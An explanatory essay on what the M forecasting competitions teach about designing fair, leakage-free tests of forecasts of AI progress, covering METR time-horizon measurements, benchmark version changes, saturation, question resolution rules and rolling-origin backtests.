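# What forecasting competitions teach about judging forecasts of AI progress

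## The forecasting competitions and the forecasts of AI progress to be judged

In a forecasting competition, several people or computer programs predict the same unseen future values, and an organiser then compares the predictions with what happened. Researchers have compared forecasting methods in roughly this way since the 1970s, mostly on business and economic data. The best-known competitions are the six M-competitions, named after their founder, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis.

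Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have had far less testing of this kind, though governments and companies already plan around them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked, points out that nobody had a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because it had not yet arrived. But researchers can test how the same forecasting methods do on questions that settle sooner, and the competitions offer some fifty years of experience in setting up such tests.

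### A competition in miniature

Suppose a shop sold 100, 106, 104, 110, 114 and 120 bicycles in six successive years. The organiser of a forecasting competition shows entrants these figures but withholds the next three, 122, 129 and 127, which they have to predict. An entrant's score is the average size of their errors, whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

| Method | Forecasts for years 7, 8 and 9 | Average miss |
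|---|---|---|
| Average of all six years | 109, 109, 109 | 17.0 |
| Last year's figure, repeated | 120, 120, 120 | 6.0 |
| Last year's figure plus the average yearly rise of 4 | 124, 128, 132 | 2.7 |
| Average of the repeated figure and the rising line | 122, 124, 126 | 2.0 |

The end of year six is the forecast origin, the date after which a forecast may use no information. The horizon is the time from the origin to an outcome, here one, two or three years. This is an out-of-sample test because the withheld figures were not used to build or choose any of the methods. Repeating last year's figure takes no skill, so it is a useful baseline, a simple method to compare every entrant with. The bottom row is a combination, a forecast made by averaging or weighting other forecasts.

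The combination wins here, but a small change in sales would have reversed the result. Had the shop sold 132 bicycles in year nine instead of 127, the rising line would have missed by 1.0 on average and the combination by 3.7. One series is weak evidence of which method is better, so organisers use hundreds or thousands. They can also move the forecast origin forward a year at a time and ask for new forecasts at each step, which is called a rolling origin. A backtest runs the whole exercise on old data, treating the outcomes as though they were still unknown. The danger is leakage, where information from after the forecast origin reaches the entrant, who may for instance remember the bicycle craze of year eight.

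### From a statisticians' quarrel to M6

Early forecasting competitions mostly met with annoyance. In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger, of the University of Nottingham, compared methods on 106 series, running every method themselves, and presented the work to the Royal Statistical Society in London. The statistician Rob Hyndman recalls in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that one audience member dismissed their combined forecasts as "non-starters". In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented a larger comparison to the Society, with 111 series and many more methods. Simple methods held up well against ARIMA models, which statisticians then admired most. ARIMA models predict each value from earlier values and earlier errors, and an analyst chose the exact form for each series using the careful Box-Jenkins procedure, named after its inventors.

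Maurice Priestley objected that a series obeys some true model, so a forecaster who identifies that model correctly cannot do better by other means. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted his theory. Chris Chatfield suspected the analysts rather than the results, saying that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins".

That was personal, but it also pointed to a real weakness in the design. If the same two people run every method, a poor result may come from how they ran it. The first M-competition, which used 1,001 series, addressed this by letting people who believed in a method run it themselves. Hyndman writes that anyone could submit forecasts, but *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reports that there were seven participants, all of whom the organiser knew and invited by telephone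 or post. The second account is safer to rely on because the organiser co-wrote it. The contest still had a large effect. Hyndman credits it with shifting researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to which ones forecast well.

The later contests grew, though not steadily. In most of them the organisers withheld figures that already existed, but entrants in M2 and M6 forecast in real time. Counts of entrants are hard to compare because some sources count people and others count methods. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, lists five human forecasters and eleven automatic methods for M2 and 24 methods for M3. The International Institute of Forecasters (2018) counted 248 individuals and teams in M4, while that contest's results paper has the figure of 61 methods in its title. For M5, Makridakis and colleagues give 30,490 series,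 each for one product in one shop. *ModelRadar* (2025), a paper on evaluating forecasts, gives 42,840, which includes the totals for departments, shops and regions.

| Contest | Year | Series | Entrants | Outcomes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | 7 participants | Hidden | Outside experts ran their own methods |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | 5 human forecasters, 11 automatic methods | Real-time, two rounds | Personal judgment and background information from companies |
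| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | 24 methods | Hidden | More series; a call for neural networks and expert systems |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | 248 individuals and teams | Hidden | Ranges as well as single numbers; hourly to weekly data; shared code |
| M5 | 2020 | 30,490 | 8,229 participants | Hidden | Shop sales that add up to larger totals; prices and promotions; a finer description of uncertainty |
| M6 | 2022–23 | 100 | Open entry, 63 prize-winners | Real-time, several rounds | Shares and traded funds; investment decisions as well as forecasts |

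The years given for M1 to M3 are when the results were published; M1 took place in 1981. Hyndman had complained that there was no large contest on financial data, and M6 filled that gap. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition* (2022) describes M6 as a duathlon, with separate winners for forecasting and for investing.

In November 2023 the organisers held a conference panel that touched on "the upcoming M7 Competition", according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M conference series*. In September 2026 the Center's home page still listed M6 as the latest competition and gave no date for an M7.

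### Four ways of forecasting AI

In his 2026 essay *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Makridakis considers what AGI would mean for management and for forecasters. The essay drew six commentaries in the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, and he had replied there by the end of the year (International Institute of Forecasters, *Access Foresight*, 2026). Most people who forecast AI progress come from outside his field, and they work in four main ways.

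Trend extrapolation fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it to forecast the value on a given date or the date a given value will be reached. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, by how long they take a skilled human, that the system completes with 50% success. Sarma and colleagues report that this time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Three more doublings from 27 hours would make 216 hours, a little over five working weeks. They would take until October 2027 at 3.6 months each, or until August 2028 at seven months each. The forecaster has to decide how far back the line should start, and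 in this case that choice changes the forecast date by ten months.

A structural model starts from assumed causes. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which estimates how much computation the human brain performs and projects when AI developers will be able to use a comparable amount. Her median date for AGI was around 2050. Tom Davidson later modelled a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is similarly detailed and gives dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. Such models usually produce a probability distribution over dates, which depends heavily on the modeller's inputs. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to the biological assumptions can shift the forecast by decades.

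Experts and crowds can forecast by judgment, without an explicit model. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. For the full automation of labour, the same group's date was 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Such a site must state in advance what will count as AGI and who decides. Settling a question by the stated rule and source is called resolution. Sarma and colleagues observe that Metaculus's rules set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. A judgmental forecast may be a date, as in these examples, or the probability of an event by a given date. In a prediction market it is a price, which traders read as a probability.

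The newest forecasters are AI systems. A language model receives a question in words, sometimes with news articles, and returns a probability. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute project that tracks how accurately these models predict real events. Its questions go beyond those in the M-competitions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) points out that many important questions, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, have no suitable series of past values. Several questions about AI also lack one.

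The "Bench" in ForecastBench is short for "benchmark", a word with two meanings here. In the competition literature, a benchmark is a standard forecasting method that entrants try to beat. In AI research, it is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. One example is MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. It is simplest to call the forecasting method a baseline and the set of tasks an AI benchmark. ForecastBench is a kind of AI benchmark, though its questions change, and a rule such as always forecasting no change could serve as a baseline on it.

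### Testing a method and testing a forecaster

*Some historical evaluations of forecasting* separates studies of which methods work from studies of which people or institutions forecast well, and places the M-competitions in the first group. Its main example of the second is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political judgment, which covered 284 experts and some 28,000 predictions. There, the scores measure how well each person forecasts, however they reached their predictions, though their reasoning may also be interesting.

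A method, by contrast, is a repeatable procedure that turns information into forecasts. The rule "last year's figure plus the average yearly rise" gives the same answer whoever applies it, and a researcher can test it on a thousand other series, or on the bicycle shop from year four. A person who has lived through 2023 cannot forecast it again. Evidence about a forecaster therefore builds up only as fast as questions resolve, and the forecaster may have changed approach in the meantime. Makridakis and colleagues suggest taking advantage of this difference by holding contests in which entrants submit code and the organisers run it from many forecast origins.

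The boundary between a method and the person using it is blurry, which was Chatfield's point. An ARIMA model that needs an expert to choose its form is partly a method and partly the expert's judgment. Most forecasts of AI progress also combine method and judgment. An extrapolation is repeatable if its maker has written down which data to use, where to start and what curve to fit. Otherwise it is one person's judgment. Anyone can rerun the code of a structural model, but the values that drive the result may be the modeller's guesses. A panel of experts can count as a method if it has fixed rules for recruiting members and averaging their answers, although its members will know more the next time they forecast.

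AI systems' forecasts are harder to judge than they seem, because a model's training data may include the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that most claims of parity with the best human forecasters rest on backtests, and that nobody has reliably reproduced that parity in large live trials.

### The decisions an organiser faces

Makridakis and colleagues reviewed seventeen past contests, including M1 to M5, and drew up ten design attributes that an organiser has to decide on.

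1. Scope. Will the contest range over many fields or stay in one? Will entrants be programs or people, and will they submit single numbers, statements of uncertainty, or decisions?
2. Diversity and representativeness. How far should the results carry? M5 used sales from ten American shops, and what worked there need not work for a grocer in China.
3. Data structure. The series may be unrelated, or they may add up to one another as shop sales do. The organiser also decides whether entrants get helpful extra information, such as weather forecasts or holidays. Even dates can be too much: in a contest like M4 they might let an entrant look up the answer.
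4. Granularity. This is the finest level of detail on offer, from one product in one shop to a whole country, and from hours to years.
5. Data availability. How many series are there, and how long is the history of each? With 100,000 series, as in M4, it is practically impossible to win by making random choices. Forecasts about new technology offer no such comfort, since their histories are short by nature.
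6. Horizon. M4 asked for up to six years ahead on yearly data but only 48 hours on hourly data. An average over all horizons can hide the one that matters to the user.
7. Evaluation set-up. The organiser can hide existing figures or run the contest live, and can use one forecast origin or several. Live contests rule out leakage of the outcome, but they are harder to run. Repeated rounds let entrants learn, though more of them drop out. Only three of the seventeen contests were live.
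8. Performance measurement. Besides the size of the errors, a contest can score how useful the forecasts were or what they cost to produce. None of the seventeen did. M6 later did measure usefulness, through the returns on entrants' investments, as the International Institute of Forecasters' *Call for Proposals* explains.
9. Baselines, which Makridakis and colleagues call benchmarks. Good candidates are the standard methods of a field and the winners of earlier contests. Several contests on Kaggle, the data-science site that also hosted M5, offered little more than a forecast of zero for everything.
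10. Learning. Can outsiders work out why the winner won? That takes published code and, ideally, hypotheses that the organisers wrote down beforehand. The organisers of M4 managed to reproduce the great majority of its entries. For M5 they could do so only for the winners, whom the rules obliged to share their code, and for a small number of the top fifty who agreed after repeated requests.

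## Choosing what to forecast

How widely a competition's results apply depends on which series or questions the organiser picks. Makridakis and colleagues report that Hyndman (2019), in *A Brief History of Forecasting Competitions*, asked future organisers to define the population from which they draw their data and to say where their findings might not apply. The population is everything the organiser wants the results to hold for, such as the daily sales of every product in every American supermarket. Readers need that definition to judge whether the sample is fair.

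### Did M4 and M5 resemble the real world?

A sample as large as M4's can still be lopsided. Almost half of its series were monthly and only 0.4% were hourly. Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 forecasting competition*, wrote that Google, where they worked, more often deals with daily, hourly and even five-minute figures. They compared M4 with the 145,000 series of daily Wikipedia page traffic that Google had used for a 2017 Kaggle contest. The Wikipedia series were more random and less seasonal. Machine-learning methods did better in that contest, while traditional time-series methods did better in M4. The difference in the data may have been a main reason, in which case the choice of series did much to determine which methods won.

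The series also differed in difficulty. Fildes (2020), in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, looked at exponential smoothing, a standard method that averages past values, giving the most weight to recent ones. Its forecasts missed by an average of about 1.7% on 1,476 of M4's daily series and 11.1% on 2,000 daily retail series. He concluded that each organisation should run a contest on its own data and use M4 only for a shortlist of methods to try.

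Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020) addressed the dispute directly in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, but they could not settle it because they assumed that M4 represents the real world. They compared older data sets with M4 and found that many may deviate from reality, which should worry anyone still testing methods on them. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) is more helpful for judging whether M4 itself is representative, because it places the series from M3, M4 and several Kaggle contests on one map by features such as trend and randomness. M3 and M4 cover a good part of the map but have too few highly random series and too few with long runs of zeros.

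M5 used sales from a single retailer, Walmart. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) argues that Walmart is unusual because it keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, while most retailers rely on them. Promotions cause jumps in sales that past sales alone do not predict, so exponential smoothing works better for a chain with few promotions. Kolassa suspects that this is why so few teams beat that baseline. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that included M5 organisers, compares the M5 series with those of two other grocers, Corporación Favorita and a large Greek chain, and finds only small differences. The two papers could both be right, since two sales series can have similar trends and amounts of noise even if promotions cause the peaks in only one of them. Running the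 M5 methods on a chain that promotes heavily would directly test whether the ranking changes.

The organisers replied in general terms by asking, "how can a forecasting competition be representative of reality?" In *The M4 competition*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) compared competitions to laboratory experiments, which teach something without reproducing the outside world. That is a fair defence of holding competitions, but it does not excuse an organiser from stating which population the competition samples.

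METR had the same problem with its software tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged the set it uses to measure time horizons, and it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had chosen the new tasks without rigid criteria. The new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the quantity METR was estimating also changed a little.

An organiser who collects the longest available series on AI will get a biased sample. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, few AI benchmarks span enough model releases to show a trend, and the available ones lean towards programming and mathematics. Those fields are natural targets for training because computers can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower. Organisers would do better to first list the capabilities and effects that matter, then look for a measure of each and record where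 none exists.

### How thin the AI record is

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead. He took 62 AI systems from the public record as it stood on 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. He recorded which measurements existed for each system, when AI benchmarks changed version, when their makers corrected them and who had produced each result.

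A common way to forecast AI is to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. This requires systems for which both are known. Costa found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems in his sample but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. METR had measured 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR measurement, and none of the seven dated from 2026, because no closed release from that year in the sample had a compute estimate. A forecaster would therefore have only seven old data points for answering a precise-sounding question such as "What METR time horizon will a system trained with ten times today's compute have?"

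The results also came from few sources. Of 71 substantive quantitative events, mostly scores on AI benchmarks, 52 (73.2%) had come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that this is as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. The percentage probably overstates the concentration somewhat, because METR publishes two figures for each of its 26 systems, one for 50% success and one for 80%, which would account for all 52 events. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%, but a flaw in METR's tasks would still affect most of the record.

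Costa chose the 62 systems to suit his planned analysis and says they are not a census, so the percentages describe only his sample. The gap between the two kinds of data is harder to attribute to his choice of systems, because it follows from what developers disclose and which systems METR tests.

### When the measure changes version

Version 1.0 of METR's time-horizon measure had 170 tasks and version 1.1 has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and switched to different testing software. When it measured the same 14 models again, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

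Costa fitted a line through seven systems that had estimates on both versions, using logarithms to base 2:

log₂(new estimate) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old estimate)

A slope of 1.206 widens the gaps between systems. Two systems that differed by a factor of 2 on the old version differ by a factor of about 2.3 on version 1.1, and a tenfold gap becomes a sixteenfold gap. Old figures therefore can't be converted into new ones by multiplying them all by the same number, as they could if the slope were exactly 1. Progress also looks faster on version 1.1. METR's doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed versions. Dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137, so the wider gaps account for most of the fall.

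The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version could correspond to an increase by a factor of 2.03 to 2.62 on the new one. Costa's method also treats the old estimates as exact, although METR's interval for GPT-5 on version 1.0 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. He calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would require measuring about 31 systems on both versions.

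The change can greatly affect a forecasting question that spans it. Suppose someone asked when a model's time horizon would first pass three hours. On version 1.0, the first model to do so was Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its results in December 2025. On version 1.1, it was GPT-5, which METR had first measured in August. Questions about growth have the same problem. From that version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the METR time horizon grew 16-fold on the old version and 59-fold on the new one. A careless resolver who took the starting figure from version 1.0 and the final figure from version 1.1 would get 25-fold.

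Growth is still the safer target when the error is in estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, varied the assumptions about those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas the time horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal growth may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A question about growth should therefore give the starting level as well as the multiple.

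Figures also change within a version. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. Question writers have to specify whether later corrections count and which of several defensible figures is official.

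### How targets fail

An AI benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so its scores no longer show which of them is stronger. Version 1.1 reached that state almost at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the enlarged task set nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

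Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She already thought her forecast was much too conservative, but METR's interval contained her entire range, so a measurement this imprecise could not have shown whether she was too high or too low. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used newer and harder tasks to reach the figure of 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anyone settling a forecast like Cotra's now has to decide whether those tasks count.

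Organisers often void a question they can no longer measure, but this can favour some forecasters over others. Suppose an organiser had asked in January whether a model would pass 20 hours on version 1.1 of METR's scale, and had promised to void the question if METR stopped trusting the scale. METR's warning in May, which it issued because models had improved so much, would have voided the question. People who expected rapid progress would lose credit on the questions where they were most likely to be right. Organisers should therefore specify in advance what will replace a saturated measure.

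Flawed items are another problem. SWE-bench Verified is an AI benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, cites analyses that put its error rate at between 5 and 10%. At the upper end of that range, a question about reaching 95% would depend on whether models could pass broken tests. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Scores can therefore rise because of leaked problems or fall because of faulty tests, without any change in ability.

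Sometimes a question can't be scored because the organisation that publishes the measure stops using it. The AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast events of 2025. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. In April, OpenAI removed one of the four categories, persuasion, from its framework. The median respondent had given a 40% chance that the persuasion level would rise, and the question resolved as not applicable. OpenAI had defined the scale, graded its own models on it and could drop it at any time, so the organisers needed a fallback rule from the start.

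Developers also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI reports that many respondents expected companies not to disclose high scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because such scores might bring scrutiny, so they were forecasting disclosure as well as ability. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the final figure came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and an untested model could plausibly have done better. The final score on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its analysis. Independent evaluators also leave gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record, and by the summer of 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. An organiser with enough money could avoid much of this problem by paying an evaluator to test a fixed list of systems on a fixed date.

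### Capabilities and impacts

High benchmark scores don't necessarily mean large practical effects. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a code base with millions of lines. A contest meant to inform decisions about jobs or regulation should include questions about practical effects, though these have their own difficulties.

| Target | Usual source | How often | What can change later | What the question must fix |
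|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | METR | Irregularly, and not for every model | Corrections, new task sets | Version, success rate, which models count |
| AI companies' revenue | Company filings and statements, press reports | Quarterly at best | Better figures replace early reports | Annualised or actual revenue, which companies |
| Share of firms using AI | US Census Bureau survey | Every two weeks | Wording of the survey question | What counts as use |
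| Employment in an industry | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | Two monthly revisions, then a yearly one | First or revised figure, comparison group |

The AI Digest's revenue question shows how a question's wording and starting figure can affect forecasts. It covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which means revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a full year. Revenue was growing all year, so a respondent who took the question to mean the total for 2025 would have answered too low. The organisers also supplied an out-of-date starting figure, which explains part of what looked like an error of judgment. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone stood at about $6.4 billion that December. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion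 from the first figure and $19.2 billion from the second.

Official statistics avoid some of these problems. The publisher has no product to sell, the definitions are public, and a survey published every two weeks gives 26 outcomes a year, enough to test a method from many forecast origins. But a change in definition can still change the results. If the Census Bureau switched from asking whether firms use AI to produce goods and services to asking whether they use it in any business function, the reported share of firms using AI would rise even if no firm had changed what it did. This would be a change of version, as with METR's tasks.

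The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a first estimate of the number of jobs each month, revises it in the following two months as more employers reply, and adjusts the whole series to tax records once a year. Anyone writing a forecasting question about employment has to specify whether it will be resolved using the first estimate, which is available sooner, or the figure as it stands a year later, which is closer to the truth.

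The harder problem with employment is working out how much of a change AI caused. Interest rates or a recession can change the number of jobs in software publishing far more than a new model does. Costa makes a similar point about results from real workplaces, which are strong evidence about the world but hard to attribute to any one AI system. A partial remedy is to ask about a difference, such as employment in software publishing relative to all private employment, so that the effect of a general recession largely cancels out. A sensible contest would include both kinds of target and report their scores separately, since a forecaster may be good at one and poor at the other.

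### Rewriting a vague question

Take the question "Will AI be able to do a month of human work by the end of 2027?" Two people could watch the same events and give opposite answers. A version that can be resolved might read:

> By 31 March 2028, will METR publish an estimate of at least 160 hours for the 50% time horizon of an AI model that was publicly available by 31 December 2027?

The organiser would publish these rules with it:

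1. The source is METR's website. The central estimate counts, however wide its interval. Corrections count if METR makes them by 31 March 2028, and later ones do not.
2. The version is the task set and method behind METR's update of 20 November 2026.
3. If METR has replaced that task set, the new one applies, and the organiser adjusts the 160 hours. The adjustment is the ratio of the new estimate to the old one for the strongest model that METR measured on both.
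4. If no model has both estimates, or if METR has measured no public model released in the second half of 2027, three judges named when the question opens decide by majority from the published evidence.

The 160 hours equal four 40-hour working weeks. Starting from November's 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months would reach that level in August 2027, while doubling every seven months would take until May 2028, so the answer would help distinguish the two trends. The extra three months leave time for publication, because METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and often publishes the result well after the model's release.

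The new question is narrower than the old one. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its human completion times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of an employee who knows the job. A forecaster could reasonably expect the new question to resolve yes and still doubt that AI could replace anyone for a month.

The third rule is only approximate. Suppose the strongest shared model scored 80 hours on the old tasks and 100 on the new ones. The rule would raise the threshold from 160 hours to 200. If the new version also stretched the scale by a slope of 1.206, the exact equivalent would be 231 hours, so the rule's threshold would be about 13% too low. That error is tolerable because the estimates themselves are, according to METR, often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

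## Keeping knowledge of the outcome out of the forecast

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, because the person who chose it could already see the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, a curve that steepens and then levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential curve. The sigmoid was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

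Growth had not passed its steepest point by the date the paper gave. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date, and METR estimated its time horizon at 138 minutes. The paper's curve was lower at its steepest point than it was two months later, so it implied a ceiling of less than five hours. Within weeks of the paper, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours. METR's newer tasks account for only part of the difference.

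Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own, and they had too few models to hold any back for a test. The comparison also favoured the sigmoid because it has an extra parameter and they had fitted it to minimise the same error used in the comparison. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Both curves therefore described the past well but implied completely different paths for the following year.

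*Sliding simulation*, a paper that followed the first M-competition, proposed choosing a method for each forecast horizon by how well it predicts data withheld from it. On 111 of the competition's series, this approach did far better than the competition's best method, but the outcomes were already public when it was tested.

### Hidden data, rolling origins and live contests

The easiest test to run is one where the organiser hides a single stretch of existing data, as in M1, M3, M4 and M5. The organiser can then score every entry as soon as the contest closes. But the hidden stretch may be unusual. M5 scored entries on the four weeks from 23 May to 19 June 2016, which include Memorial Day and the basketball finals but no Thanksgiving or Christmas, and Makridakis and colleagues count this as a drawback. The figures were also four years old, so the test relied on entrants neither finding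 them nor remembering the period.

A rolling origin spreads the test over several periods. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) set out the choices a tester has to make. Researchers had often left these choices unexplained, which made their results hard to replicate. One choice is whether to re-estimate a method's coefficients at each new origin or only give it the new figures. Another is whether the method is fitted to the whole history or to a fixed-length window that moves with the origin. Rolling tests take more work, and if people have to submit forecasts each time, anyone who missed the early rounds is excluded. The earliest origins have little data before them. Successive tests also share most of their history, so ten origins provide less evidence than ten separate tests.

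M2 and M6 were stricter still, because entrants had to forecast figures that did not exist yet. Entrants could use any current information, whereas the organiser of a backtest would have to police what information they used. However, a live test of three-year forecasts takes three years and covers only one three-year period. Even in a live contest about AI, some entrants could know the outcome early, because a developer's staff may know a model's score weeks before the public does.

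### A rolling-origin test on AI releases

Ge and colleagues reproduce METR's list of state-of-the-art models with their release dates. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the gaps between successive releases on the list were 84, 40, 44, 81, 51, 84, 29 and 104 days. Suppose we used two simple methods to forecast the wait for the next release, starting once three gaps were known.

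| Forecast origin | Gaps the methods may use | Last gap repeated | Average gap | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 (o1) | 84, 40, 44 | 44 | 56 | 81 |
| 24 February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 84, 40, 44, 81 | 81 | 62 | 51 |
| 16 April 2025 (o3) | 84, 40, 44, 81, 51 | 51 | 60 | 84 |
| 9 July 2025 (Grok 4) | 84, 40, 44, 81, 51, 84 | 84 | 64 | 29 |
| 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 84, 40, 44, 81, 51, 84, 29 | 29 | 59 | 104 |

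The average gap missed by 28 days and the repeated gap by 46. Each row uses only gaps that had ended by its origin, but starting the series in June 2024 still relies on hindsight. Earlier gaps had been as long as 656 days, and in December 2024 nobody knew that the short ones would last. If the average covers every gap since GPT-2 in February 2019, it misses by 138 days, far more than the repeated gap. A strict test would choose a new starting point at each origin, by a rule that uses only data available at the time.

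The dates also leak later knowledge into the forecast. Nobody could know that a model belonged on the list until METR had tested it, and METR first published its measure in 2025, so nobody could have made the December 2024 forecast on that date. The test should date each model by when its score was published.

### What M5's validation scores were worth

Entrants in the M5 competition could practise before the final test (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M5 Accuracy competition*, 2020). In the validation phase, from 3 March to 31 May 2020, teams had 1,913 days of sales data and forecast the next 28 days. They could submit five entries a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. On 1 June the organisers released the actual sales for those 28 days and asked for forecasts of the following 28. Teams got no feedback in this test phase, and each had to choose one entry as final.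 If a team didn't choose, the system used the team's entry with the best validation score.

At the final evaluation, 48.4% of the 5,507 teams beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If every team had chosen its best entry, 63.7% would have. Against the strongest baseline, a version of exponential smoothing, the figures were 7.5% and 12.2%. The organisers attribute the gap to many teams failing to pick their best method, probably because validation scores were misleading.

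The gap between 48.4% and 63.7% amounts to 844 teams that had an entry that beat the naive forecast but chose one that did not. Most teams submitted only one entry, so these 844 were at least three in ten of the teams that had a choice.

Better judgment could not have helped all of them, because the entry that turns out best of twenty is there partly by luck, and nobody could have known which it would be. Luck also distorts validation scores. If twenty equally good methods have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top one will look about 1.9 points better than it is, and that advantage will vanish in the next period. Trying more variants increases the overestimate. Teams can protect themselves by validating on several periods, trying fewer variants and keeping one final period untouched until they have chosen.

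### How later information gets into AI data

Corrected scores can easily leak later information into a backtest. A backtest with a forecast origin in December 2025 should use METR's original estimate for GPT-5, because the version 1.1 figure didn't come out until January 2026. Anyone who downloads the current table gets the later figure. Financial researchers know this problem well. In 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

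A second leak occurs when a company announces a model before anyone has scored it. For some weeks, forecasters know that the model exists, and perhaps that its maker is excited about it, but they don't know its score. A data set sorted by release date wrongly includes the score from the first day.

Analysts also remember what happened. Someone who backtests trend methods in 2026 knows that reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and sped up progress, and is unlikely to choose a method that would have missed this. Writing down the backtest's rules before calculating any errors helps a little, but the analyst still knows the history.

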